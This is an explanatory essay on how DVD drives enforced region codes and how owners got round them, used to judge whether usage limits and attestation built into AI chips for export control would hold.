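# DVD region codes as a precedent for usage limits built into AI chips

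## Why compare a DVD drive with an AI chip?

DVD region codes are markings on video discs that limit playback to one or more of eight regions of the world. From about 2000, makers of computer DVD drives enforced these codes in the drive's built-in software, and many owners removed the limit by replacing that software. Some researchers now propose usage limits for AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. A usage limit is a rule that a device enforces on its owner by refusing or slowing some use.

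With both a region-coded DVD drive and a usage-limited AI chip, the manufacturer builds a rule into the device and then hands it to the person the rule restrains. That person can open the device, keep it offline or replace its software, in private and without hurry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chip security designers have mainly tried to protect users from outsiders who want their secrets, whereas designers of a chip that restricts its users must treat "the users themselves" as possible attackers.

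Owners have physical possession of both DVD drives and AI chips, so the history of the DVD region lock may help predict whether usage limits built into AI chips will hold. How much it helps depends on why the DVD lock failed and whether the same causes are present in AI chips.

### Firmware and reflashing

Firmware is software that controls a device's hardware at a low level. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft for NIST, Regenscheid (2017) pointed out that a single computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, including storage controllers and graphics processing units (GPUs). A DVD drive is a storage device and the best-known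 AI chips are GPUs, so the two have firmware in common.

Reflashing means replacing a device's stored firmware with another version. Makers do it to fix faults, and owners sometimes do it for their own reasons. It carries some risk, since a device with damaged firmware may not start. Regenscheid warned that a successful attack on firmware could disable a system permanently, or until the original manufacturer reprogrammed it. Some firmware never changes after it leaves the factory. Where it can change, a rule written in firmware is only as strong as the device's control over which versions it accepts, because a device that accepts any version will accept one without the rule.

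### AI chips and the reasons for export controls

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Developers of leading models use these expensive chips in very large numbers. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, and O'Gara and colleagues mention training clusters of more than 100,000 chips. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule can therefore cover AI chips without affecting nearly all other electronics.

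Governments restrict exports of AI chips because the same chips serve civilian and hostile purposes. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance among the dangers that worry American policymakers. The United States imposed sweeping restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022.

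Those restrictions apply mostly at the point of sale, but chips can be shipped elsewhere afterwards. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country. This gap explains much of the interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI hardware that report, prove or restrict its location or use.

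### Signed firmware, roots of trust and attestation

A maker can control which firmware a device accepts by signing it. The maker uses a secret private key to create a cryptographic signature, which the device checks before running the firmware. The device holds a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. If anyone alters the firmware, even slightly, the signature no longer matches. On an iPhone, for example, a security module ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, as CNAS describes. An owner who writes a different version cannot sign it and would have to find a flaw in the checking process to run it.

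If each program checks the next, something else must check the first one. The root of trust does this. It is the part of a chip that holds its keys and makes the first security checks, on which all later checks depend. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Many computers go through this sequence of checks every time they start. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes a version in which a root of trust in the hardware confirms the first piece of firmware. Later pieces can then be checked in turn, up to the operating system. If the root is compromised, all the later checks are worthless, so designers try to put it where nobody can rewrite it.

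Both of these devices protect a machine from the inside, and attestation lets someone elsewhere check the result. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three parties. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a third party with something at stake uses the verdict to decide how to treat the device. In one of the document's examples, a bank's system refuses to deal with a machine that it cannot confirm is in a good state. In another, which is closer to the DVD problem, a manufacturer wants to hide an AI model inside its product from attackers who may include the customer.

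*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has some form of keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and remote attestation. The DVD drives of 2000 are therefore a poor guide to how much checking a modern chip does. But Ansari adds that the designers of these features built them for cloud computing, where many customers share machines, and did not aim to protect the chip from physical attack.

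### Reporting, proving and refusing

A built-in mechanism can report a fact, such as which country a chip is in. It can prove that fact to an outsider who has no reason to believe the owner. It can also block or slow some uses of the device.

The difference between reporting and proving matters when the owner lies. A database entry that places a chip in Singapore is a report, and it is only as reliable as the person who typed it. Suppose instead that a server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a key that its owner cannot read. If the reply arrives too quickly to have come from China, the server's operator has something much closer to proof. Refusing differs from both because it can happen entirely inside the device, without an outsider.

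Other authors use similar categories. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. These only roughly match reporting, proving and refusing, since Ansari puts location tracking under monitoring although it can rely on signed replies of the kind just described. Burga uses just two categories, oversight (knowing where chips are and what they do) and rule enforcement (making them less useful in the wrong place). O'Gara and colleagues show that the same information can serve either purpose. A regulator could learn a chip's location and decide what to do about it, or the chip could work out its own location and restrict itself.

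Evasion is easier to detect with some of these mechanisms than with others. An owner can easily disconnect a chip that regularly confirms its location, but the confirmations then stop, and Burga argues that their absence would itself alert officials and show them where to look. The argument is sound as long as honest owners keep their chips connected. Some may not want to, since O'Gara and colleagues list data centres that isolate themselves from outside networks for security as an unsolved difficulty. A device that merely refuses sends no confirmations, so its owner can remove the rule without anyone else finding out.

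An RPC-2 drive enforced region codes in its own firmware, and it did so only by refusing discs. *Region Settings*, which Moriyasu wrote for Mac users at the University of Utah, explains that the owner could change the region five times, after which the drive kept the last choice and rejected discs from other regions. Software on the owner's computer could read the setting and the number of changes left, but the drive sent nothing to a film studio or a regulator.

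Much current policy on AI chips concerns reporting and proof rather than limits on use. The main example is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the ways of tracking chips that the draft would allow: inspections of facilities, assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips. (The bill calls these assurances "attestations", but they are reports, without the cryptographic backing of attestation by a chip.) The committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". None of these measures stops a chip from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that such location checks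 create no kill switch.

Plans for international agreements on AI go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found on-site inspectors in seven, kill switches in four and licences enforced by a chip's firmware in three. The mechanisms that can block a chip's use are the least ready. Ansari expects software location checks to need only engineering effort, while hardware off-switches still need research and development.

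The DVD drive is a direct precedent for the part of the AI chip agenda that is furthest from use. It is an indirect precedent for the rest, but it still matters there because, if a chip's firmware produces the reports, an owner who could replace that firmware might falsify them.

### What would count as the lock holding

Whether a lock has worked depends on what its makers wanted it to do. It helps to separate four standards, because a lock can meet one and fail another.

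The strictest standard for a lock is that nobody gets round it. Ansari rejects this as a goal for AI chips and argues that physical protection can be useful to governments without being perfect. O'Gara and colleagues are more demanding, and think protection against tampering may have to be unusually reliable because secret evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. Even they ask for strong evidence that evasion is costly enough, not a guarantee that it never happens.

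A looser standard is that few owners bypass the limit. This standard suits AI chips fairly well, because training a leading model takes so many of them that fifty unlocked chips are a much smaller problem than fifty thousand. Export enforcement already works on this basis. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to find and disrupt the large rings. But the tolerable number of unlocked chips shrinks over time. CNAS notes that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach any given dangerous capability.

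Another measure is whether evasion costs more than compliance, which is what Ansari wants for companies and well-resourced private groups. Burga's draft rule adds that the time or money needed should grow with the number of chips unlocked. Otherwise an expert might work for a year on the first bypass and everyone else could copy it with almost no time or money, so the average per chip would soon be close to zero. Physical tampering has to be repeated on each chip, so its cost does grow with the number, and Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to do it to thousands. It is hard to say how much any added cost would deter. Feldgoise expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive and to deter some of it, but calls the exact amount unknowable.

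The last standard is that someone notices the tampering. Engineers call a device tamper-evident if it is sure to show that someone has altered it, and tamper-resistant if it is hard to alter. Ansari's model for AI chips is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of cheating but have no power to switch off a reactor. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* likewise values location checks partly because they would give investigators leads, though it says the checks have significant shortcomings. An RPC-2 drive could hardly have met this standard, because nobody outside the owner's home could inspect it.

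How useful detection is depends on who owns the chips. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of owner: those who will spend little on evasion and fear being caught, those who will spend a great deal but still want to hide it, and those who will spend a great deal and do not care who knows. Detection can restrain the first two groups, but a government in the third can let inspectors see everything and keep using the chips.

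## How did DVD drives enforce region codes?

### Why film studios wanted regions

Film studios used to release films at different times in different countries. Cinema prints were expensive, so a distributor could save money by reusing them in a second market after the first had finished with them. Videotape did little to disrupt these schedules, because television standards differed between countries and many machines could not play foreign tapes. The DVD removed that barrier. Marks and Turnbull (1999) explained in *Technical Protection Measures* that, without region codes, a disc from one country would have played anywhere in the world, in several languages. They knew the negotiations from the inside but were not neutral, since Marks was a lawyer at Time Warner and Turnbull represented the electronics maker Matsushita.

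For example, a summer film might open in the Northern Hemisphere in July and in the Southern Hemisphere the following January. By January the DVD would probably be on sale in the north, and traders could ship copies south to compete with the cinemas there. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses the protection system for DVDs, presents regions as a benefit to viewers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, without regions nobody could buy a disc until the film had finished its cinema run worldwide. This assumes studios would have kept their staggered schedules and delayed the discs, but they could instead have opened films everywhere at once.

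Region codes also protected territorial rights, because different companies often controlled the same film in different countries. Stanford University's *Region Control Demystified* gives the example of Disney letting Warner Bros. release Disney films in Asia in return for the right to distribute Warner's films in Europe. Under such a deal, each imported disc could take a sale from the local rights holder.

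Studios also wanted to charge different prices in different countries, which they could do if buyers in an expensive country could not play discs from a cheap one. Marks and Turnbull do not list pricing among the studios' reasons, and DVD CCA's answer mentions only release dates.

### The marking on the disc

A DVD stores its region code in one byte, which has eight binary digits (bits), one for each region. A player may play the disc if the bit for its region is 0 and must reject it if the bit is 1. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2003), a digital rights group, described this system to the US Copyright Office when it sought permission for Americans to play foreign discs.

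The eight bits also form a number. Each region's value is a power of two, and the code is the sum of the values of the excluded regions.

| Region | Main areas | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, Canada | 1 |
| 2 | Most of Europe, Japan, Middle East, South Africa | 2 |
| 3 | Southeast Asia, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong | 4 |
| 4 | Latin America, Australia, New Zealand | 8 |
| 5 | Most of Africa, Russia, South Asia | 16 |
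| 6 | Mainland China | 32 |
| 7 | Pre-release and other special copies | 64 |
| 8 | Aircraft, cruise ships and similar venues | 128 |

A disc that plays only in region 1 excludes regions 2 to 8, so its code is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 254. A disc for regions 1, 2 and 4 excludes regions 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so its code is 4 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 244. A disc that excludes no region has the code 0. Every combination of regions produces a different total, so a single number specifies where a disc may play.

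The factory writes the region code when it makes the disc, and the owner cannot change it. But a player or drive that didn't check the code would play the disc anywhere, so the studios needed manufacturers to build in a check.

### One disc in two drives

On a computer, the drive reads the disc and separate player software shows the film. Many commercial discs are encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). The disc's producer scrambles the film with a title key, then encrypts the title key with a disc key. Licensed player software has its own keys, which it uses to decrypt the disc key, then the title key, and then the film. Before the software can get the disc key and title key from the disc, it must show the drive that it is a licensed player, through an exchange called authentication.

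Suppose someone in France buys an American disc with the code 254 and puts it into a computer with an RPC-1 drive. The player software completes the authentication, reads the region code and compares it with its own region setting, which is 2. The code excludes region 2, so the software does not play the disc. The drive plays no part in this check. The region setting is also stored outside the drive. On Macs with RPC-1 drives, Moriyasu explains, Apple's player software stored it in the computer's memory. The same drive would have read the same disc with software that ignored region codes.

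An RPC-2 drive stores its region setting internally, and its firmware compares that setting with the code on the disc. If they do not match, the drive does not provide the title key, according to a reader's comment on *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the licence rules. The player software then has no key from the drive to unscramble the film. The Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that the software also checked the region, so an RPC-2 system checked it twice.

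This moved the lock from a program that the owner could easily replace to firmware inside a sealed device.

### Five changes of region

A standalone DVD player had one permanent region, but computer makers could not accept that for drives. Marks and Turnbull report that manufacturers often did not know where a drive would end up, because computer companies moved products between markets as demand changed. After weeks of work on the problem, the studios and computer makers agreed that owners could reset the region a limited number of times. Since this would take time to design, they allowed a simpler first phase in which software set the region. The licence calls the two stages Phase I and Phase II, which correspond to RPC-1 and RPC-2.

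RPC-1 was stricter than RPC-2 on paper. The licence wording in *Phase I Control Clause Samples*, from Law Insider's database of contract clauses, barred makers from letting the owner change the region after first setting it. RPC-2 gave the owner more freedom to change the region, but its limit was harder to avoid.

A new drive usually left the factory with no region, and the first commercial disc someone played on it set the region. The owner could then change the region up to five times before it became permanent. Moriyasu gives the example of a student who buys a Mac abroad, plays local rentals on it and later takes it home to the United States.

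Under Law Insider's *Phase II Control Sample Clauses*, authorised service centres with special equipment could restore the owner's allowance of five changes, up to a total of 25. (The clause mentions five "reinitializations", which would seem to allow 30 changes, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation counted four further sets of five after the original one, which makes 25.) Only the drive's manufacturer could restart the process for a new owner. One reader of the Princeton post asked what would happen if a prankster bought a computer, used up all five changes, left the drive set to Africa and returned it to the shop. Under these rules, the shop would have needed a service centre or the manufacturer to reset the drive. If the shop hadn't noticed the problem, the next buyer would presumably have had a drive locked to Africa's region.

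The drive stored its region and the number of region changes used, which its firmware counted. Moving the drive to another computer or reinstalling the operating system therefore did not reset the limit of five changes.

Most sources date the switch to RPC-2 to 1 January 2000, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation applies that date to when a drive was on sale, while a reader of the Princeton post applies it to when the drive was built. The licence also had a transition period (Law Insider, *Regional Playback Control Sample Clauses*), so the change in shops was probably gradual. Moriyasu's guide still covered both RPC-1 and RPC-2 drives in 2006.

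### Why drive makers complied

A contract, not a general law, required manufacturers to put region checks in their drives. Some buyers may have thought otherwise. A PC manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Regional Playback Information for DVD* told customers that copyright laws required each film to be restricted to a region.

In spring 1996, the studios and consumer electronics makers proposed a law that would have forced digital recording devices to obey copy-protection markings. Marks and Turnbull recall that computer companies unanimously rejected it. The companies did not want government involved in designing computers, and they thought the markings were too insecure to justify the effort. They insisted on encryption instead. Matsushita and Toshiba then developed CSS, and the three industries negotiated the conditions for using it.

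CSS gave the studios leverage over every company that wanted its products to play commercial films. To unscramble the discs legitimately, a company needed secret keys and technical information that came only with a licence. The licensor could therefore add conditions that had little to do with encryption, including region control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation concluded from public information that region control and CSS were technically independent but tied together by the licence. Marks and Turnbull explain that the studios used the licence because the industry working group that had agreed on regions had no power to impose them.

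The licence cost little compared with the value of access to the film market. It carried no royalties, and Matsushita's *Amended and Restated CSS Interim License Agreement* (1999) set a fee of one million yen for each category of product. DVD CCA later took over the licensing. Its December 2000 *CSS License Agreement* with the software company InterVideo let film companies sue a licensee themselves if it broke the rules. They could not claim damages, but they could ask a judge to stop the licensee from selling the product. Marks and Turnbull considered this a credible threat.

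Matsushita's agreement also shows that a contract could tighten the rules for new drives but not for the drives, possibly millions, that people already owned. Each product had to meet the version of the specifications in force when the maker produced it. If Matsushita changed the specifications, licensees normally had 18 months to adapt, or about 60 days for an emergency change that needed no major redesign.

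The contract did not bind those owners either. As the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out, they had not signed it and could not read its confidential terms. DVD CCA says that when it learns of a product that lets users disable the protections, it takes the matter up with the manufacturer. To act against owners, the studios had to rely on separate laws against circumvention.

### How hard the lock had to be to remove

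Seltzer (2010), in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good*, explained why a studio that distrusts its customers has to control the makers of their equipment. Customers need a way to unscramble the film, so the studio hides the key in a device and requires the manufacturer to restrict what the device does. These restrictions are of little use if customers can switch them off. The licence therefore had to cover both how a drive behaved and how easily someone could change that behaviour.

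In a 2021 filing, DVD CCA and AACS LA (which licenses similar protection for Blu-ray discs) called these two sets of requirements compliance rules and robustness rules. Compliance rules cover refusing a disc from the wrong region, and robustness rules cover making that refusal difficult to remove.

For RPC-1, the licence required the region check to be "closely coupled" with the authentication and unscrambling parts, so that nobody could swap out the check and still play films. Where an operating system handled regions, the same software also had to do other work essential to playback, so that removing one function would break the rest. For RPC-2, the public clause required the drive to hold the region setting, either fixed in its hardware or as a programmed element. The Electronic Frontier Foundation understood the robustness rules to require, more generally, that users could not readily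 modify how a player responded to region codes.

The rules for software were more specific. The Princeton post quotes a requirement that nobody be able to defeat the protections with "widely accessible tools" such as debuggers and decompilers, which show how a program works. Even with professional equipment, this was supposed to be difficult. According to the post, no software player could meet this standard, because people can figure out any program with such tools. The post also expresses surprise at how much of the licence dealt with regions, which had their own robustness requirements.

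Marks and Turnbull wrote that the studios meant region control, like copy protection, "to keep honest people honest" and not to stop everyone. The industries had also agreed that protection should add very little cost or complexity to products. These aims limited how strong the lock could be, and manufacturers had little reason to exceed the minimum, since a stronger region lock would not have attracted buyers. Marks and Turnbull admit that the meaning of robustness was controversial and that some licensees fell short. By early 1999, before RPC-2 arrived, easily defeated standalone players had led to what they call "widespread flouting" of the region system.

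### No outside check on the firmware

Anyone who replaced an RPC-2 drive's firmware could alter the region check, the count of region changes and the limit on them at once. The public clauses on RPC-2 specify where the region setting must be and how often the owner may change it, but they do not require attestation that the drive still runs the manufacturer's firmware. The technical specifications were confidential, so individual makers may have had protections that are not in the public record.

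CSS authentication let the drive test whether it was dealing with licensed player software, but it did not test the drive's own firmware. If a player's keys leaked, the makers of new discs could leave out the data those keys needed, and the player would no longer work with new releases. But those keys belonged to the product that unscrambled the film, which on a computer was usually the software. Withdrawing them would have stopped everyone who used that software from playing new releases with it, without disabling an altered drive.

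In October 2000, studios began selling some region 1 discs with an extra check called region code enhancement. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, code on the disc read the player's region settings and showed an error message if more than one region was active. This was closer to an outside check because it came from the disc rather than the player, but it examined only the settings and did not report the result to the studio.

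The main protection for a drive's firmware may have been that few people knew how to change it. Another reader of the Princeton post thought region enforcement in drives was "pretty robust" for this reason and added that people hesitated to install unofficial firmware because it might destroy the drive.

Region 8 drives were a small group of products for airlines, cruise ships, hotels and similar businesses. The DVD CCA agreement required sellers to record these sales and give the licensor buyers' names and addresses on request. Buyers had to agree by contract to use the drives only in such businesses and to restrict resale. Sellers could supply consumer products that kept the film protected to "any person or entity" without keeping such records.

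## How did owners get round the region lock, and what did it still achieve?

Owners had five main ways to play a disc from another region. Only one changed the firmware of a computer drive, and two did not involve a computer.

| Route | Who did the skilled work | Who could reuse it | What the owner risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement firmware for a drive | A programmer who had studied that drive | Owners of the same model | A ruined drive or a lost warranty |
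| Unlock code for a standalone player | Usually the manufacturer | Owners of the same model | Very little |
| Playing software that ignored regions | The software's programmers | Most computer owners | Legal trouble in some countries |
| Copies without the region code | The programmers of copying software | Anyone who received a copy | A copyright claim |
| Region-free player | The manufacturer or a shop | Every buyer | A higher price, sometimes a lost warranty |

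### The five routes

Owners could defeat the RPC-2 lock by replacing the drive's firmware. Writing the replacement took unusual skill, because someone had to work out how a particular drive handled regions and then remove the limit. Everyone else with the same model only had to find the file and risk installing it. Even a successful installation could void the warranty. Some versions made an RPC-2 drive behave like an RPC-1 drive. Some playback software did not work properly with RPC-1 drives, so programmers also wrote firmware that the computer still identified as RPC-2 but that allowed unlimited region changes.

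Standalone players were much easier to unlock. Seltzer notes that owners could unlock many early models with a few extra presses on the remote control. The manufacturer had already done the skilled work by building in a way to change the region. Websites published the codes, and each code worked for everyone who owned that model.

Other players needed a hardware change, which a technician had to repeat on each machine. *Region Codes and the Territorial Mess* (Yu, 2012), a law professor's study of the whole system, quotes the DVD expert Jim Taylor as saying that such a modification voided the warranty but was not illegal. This was the only method whose cost rose steadily with the number of players.

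On a computer, player software could bypass the region check without any change to the drive. By November 1999 programmers had broken the CSS encryption, and free software that ignored region codes could then unscramble a film without the title key that a locked drive withheld. The software still needed the scrambled data, which some RPC-2 drives would not supply from a disc of the wrong region. Yu cites a report that several studio executives regretted letting DVDs play on computers, because the encryption was so easy to break.

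Copying software could produce a version of the film with no region code, which would play on an ordinary locked player. The player's lock still worked, but the copy had no code for it to reject. Watching the copy took no skill or special equipment. Making it could infringe copyright, though, whereas playing a foreign disc the owner had bought did not.

The last option was to buy a player that accepted every region, or a second player from the disc's region. Many shops sold players they had already modified, often for much more than a locked model. Yu points out that importing a player was expensive and inconvenient, and that the owner might struggle to get it repaired.

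A stronger lock on computer drives would therefore have changed little for a household with a standalone region-free player. The studios needed every common type of device to enforce the lock, because an owner could play the disc on any device that didn't.

### Why manufacturers helped

Manufacturers had to build the lock but gained little from it. If an owner removed it, the studio or its local distributor lost the disc sale, but the manufacturer had already sold the player. Yu quotes the legal scholar Rostam Neuwirth, who explains that makers saved money by designing the same hardware for the whole world and setting the region at the end of production. A setting made so late was probably also easier for an owner to change.

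Customers also preferred players with fewer restrictions. Techdirt's *People Would Pay A Hell Of A Lot More* (2017) describes preliminary research from the University of Glasgow on what buyers would pay for DVD players. On average, they would pay $19 more for any feature that made a player compatible with more material, and $30 more for a player that could play open file formats. The absence of region locks had what the researchers called a "moderately significant" effect on price. The research was done long after the DVD's peak, so it is only rough evidence of what buyers wanted in 2000.

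Smaller brands took advantage of this demand. One Californian company undercut the major manufacturers by selling players that were easy to unlock for under $200 in large American electronics chains. By the mid-2000s some makers openly told customers how to turn off the region check, and some players seem to have left the factory with it off.

Larger companies had more reason to cooperate. Sony, for example, owned both a film studio and an electronics business, and Yu suggests that such a group might refuse to sell multiregion players for fear of hurting its own films. Other electronics makers wanted good relations with the studios because films helped to sell their products. The licence exposed all of them to court orders, but a few companies that were less cautious were enough to give the public a choice.

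### Region code enhancement

The studios responded with region code enhancement, the extra check on some region 1 discs. *Time Warner "improves" its DVD region coding* (2000), a post on a community weblog, pointed readers to a leaked memo about Warner's plan and said Sony meant to follow. *The Patriot* was the first film to use the check, according to an Australian newspaper that Yu cites.

Early region-free players accepted all regions at once. Enhanced discs blocked them by checking that the player was set to region 1 only. If it wasn't, the viewer saw a map of the world's regions and could not skip past it.

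Yu describes the check as a success against multiregion players, and it did stop those that left every region switched on. But it relied on a setting inside the player that the owner or manufacturer controlled. Many newer players matched their region to each disc automatically, or let the owner choose one region at a time. The check could not distinguish such a player from an ordinary American one.

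The check also caused problems on some unmodified region 1 players. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, whom Yu cites, noted that some older players were incompatible with the new discs. The studios used the system on only a small number of releases.

The region lock could still have given studios some power over small countries. Yu quotes Dunt, Gans and King (2002), who considered in *The Economic Consequences of DVD Regional Restrictions* what might happen if Australia required all players to be region-free. Enhanced discs would not work on those players, so studios would have to make a separate version for Australia. The economists thought this might cost more than the Australian market was worth, in which case some films would never come out there on DVD.

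### What the law allowed

In the United States, the main legal risk came from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans making, importing or distributing technology designed mainly to bypass a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. If a region check is such a measure, supplying an unlock code or a region-free player can be unlawful, even if the customer only wants to watch a disc bought in a shop.

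Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, leaned towards this reading in 2003. Yu quotes her view that people who watched foreign discs on multiregion players "probably would be circumventing" a protection measure. She also accepted that watching a lawfully bought foreign disc did not infringe copyright, so on her view an owner could break the rule against circumvention without infringing.

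The proposal to exempt region codes drew more comments than any other that year. Over a hundred people supported it, most of whom had bought discs abroad that would not play on their American players. The Librarian of Congress, who decides such requests, did not grant the exemption.

Two federal appeals court decisions in 2004 supported the opposite view. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a dispute over garage door openers, the court held that circumvention violates section 1201 only if it is reasonably related to a right that copyright law protects. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, the court refused to apply section 1201 to a company that helped rivals sell cartridges for Lexmark's printers. Yu concludes that the law was unsettled but that these cases favoured multiregion players. His reading is plausible, but neither case involved films, and a DVD has a much stronger claim to copyright protection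 than a garage door opener.

Software that broke the CSS encryption was riskier, because the encryption protected films against copying as well as enforcing the studios' other rules. Film studios won a case over such software, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in 2001.

Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), objected to the region lock itself. In December 2000 the ACCC warned shoppers that players bought in Australia would generally reject foreign discs, although people could lawfully import discs for their own use. It was investigating whether the lock raised prices, and it asked the Australian subsidiaries of American film companies to justify the system. The ACCC's chairman, Allan Fels, warned that an agreement among manufacturers to restrict regions could breach competition law (Webster, 2001, in *Australian IT*).

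A dispute over Sony's games console then tested whether Australian copyright law protected region codes. In *Game over for Sony PlayStation*, the ACCC welcomed a first ruling that the codes did not prevent copying and so did not deserve protection. In 2003 an appeal court ruled for Sony. The console used the same mechanism to block copies and to enforce regions, so the region lock was hard to separate, in law, from the copy protection.

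The ACCC's *Submission to Digital Agenda Review* (2003) warned that copyright owners might now sue shops that sold modified DVD players, and asked for a change in the law. The regulator said it knew of no action by studios or manufacturers to stop such modifications. Australia's High Court reversed the appeal ruling in 2005, and the country's later circumvention rules left region-free DVD players legal.

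New Zealand's Copyright Act explicitly denies legal protection to region codes and to the mechanisms in players that enforce them. Shops there could openly sell players whose legal status in the United States was doubtful, and owners in both countries could get unlock codes on the internet.

### How many owners had unlocked players

The best available figures, both reported by Yu, cover standalone players outside the United States. A market research firm estimated in 2001 that about 64 percent of the DVD players in use in Europe could play discs from several regions, although the share seemed to be falling as the market grew. Taylor and his co-authors put the figure above 50 percent of players sold in most countries outside the United States.

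These numbers are less precise than they look. Taylor's figure includes players that owners could modify but perhaps never did, and the European figure includes players that could play foreign discs, whether or not anyone used them that way. Even so, if half or more of the players in a market can ignore the lock, it fails the standard that only a few owners should be able to bypass it.

Yu gives no percentage for the United States and says only that multiregion players were becoming more common. Americans probably had less use for them because Hollywood released most of its films there first. Television standards were a further obstacle. Most American players could not handle discs in PAL, the format common in Europe and Australia, so an American who unlocked the region might still have been unable to watch a British disc. Almost all players sold in PAL countries, once unlocked, could play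 American discs on a suitable television.

Nobody appears to have counted how many computer drive owners installed replacement firmware, how many drives they ruined, or how many people used up their five region changes. RPC-2 may have held for most drive owners because they never tried to defeat it, or because they had an easier way to watch foreign discs. Either explanation would weaken it as a precedent, because we can learn little about a lock's strength unless owners try to defeat it.

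The lock stopped some people. The ACCC expected that many customers would be disappointed after buying discs overseas without knowing about regions, and the Americans who wrote to the Copyright Office had run into the same problem. These ordinary buyers of legitimate discs were probably less likely than enthusiasts to know about unlock codes.

### Did the lock keep prices apart?

Yu thinks regional pricing worked better in theory than in practice, because the regions did not group countries by what people could afford. Region 4 included both Australia and Haiti, and region 5 combined Russia, India and most of Africa. A studio that charged one price across region 4 would have had to overcharge Haitians or undercharge Australians. Studios might also prefer to sell a few expensive discs to a poor country's wealthy minority.

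The regions were therefore a crude tool for setting prices, but studios could still set different prices for whole regions, such as North America and Europe. The ACCC began investigating the effect on Australian prices in 2000, but in its 2003 submission it still said only that consumers "may pay more". No study appears to have measured how much of any price difference came from region codes rather than taxes, local demand or the cost of shipping discs.

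### What happened to release dates in New Zealand

Release dates offer better evidence, because New Zealand changed its import rules twice while the region lock remained in place. In *Parallel Importation and Service Quality*, Burgess and Evans used these changes to study parallel imports, which are legitimate goods that traders bring into a country without the local rights holder's consent.

In May 1998 New Zealand unexpectedly legalised parallel imports of copyright goods. The law was unclear on whether shops could rent out imported films, but many did from 1999. The main importer's records show 41,993 copies of 307 films. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that such rentals were illegal, and the trade stopped.

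Many of these discs came from the United States, so customers needed players that weren't limited to region 4. Burgess and Evans list the region code as one of three handicaps for importers, along with a censor's fee of NZ$1,500 for each new title and the lack of the revenue-sharing deals that local distributors offered to rental shops. Even so, customers paid NZ$10 a night for an imported disc while the film was still in cinemas, compared with NZ$7 for an ordinary new release.

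New Zealand's cinema revenue fell by 13 percent in real terms in 2000. To see whether imported DVDs were responsible, Burgess and Evans compared the takings of 183 films, adjusting for how well each had done in American cinemas and how late it reached New Zealand. Their estimates imply that a film earned about 29 percent less if an imported DVD arrived on the day it opened in cinemas, and about 19 percent less if the DVD arrived 90 days after opening. The evidence that timing mattered was weaker.

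Distributors also seem to have brought films to New Zealand sooner. Across 792 films, the average delay after the American release was about 220 days outside the import period and 123 days during it, but the import period explained only 3 percent of the variation in delays. Among the 403 films that earned more than $10 million in the United States, the delay was already about 97 days, and imports made no detectable difference. The effect was therefore limited to smaller films, which distributors had previously held back the longest.

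The region lock was in place before, during and after the trade, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many more discs shops would have imported without it. Despite the lock, shops imported enough discs to hurt cinemas. A court ruling stopped that trade because rental shops were businesses that rights holders could find and sue, but it did not affect people who bought discs overseas and watched them at home.

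### Shorter delays elsewhere

By this time, studios were already shortening the delays the lock was supposed to protect. Dunt and her co-authors, whom Yu quotes, found that the international release of *Braveheart* took seven months in 1995, while that of *The Patriot* took only one in 2000. *The Patriot* was also the first film to carry the enhanced region check, although its short cinema release left little for the check to protect.

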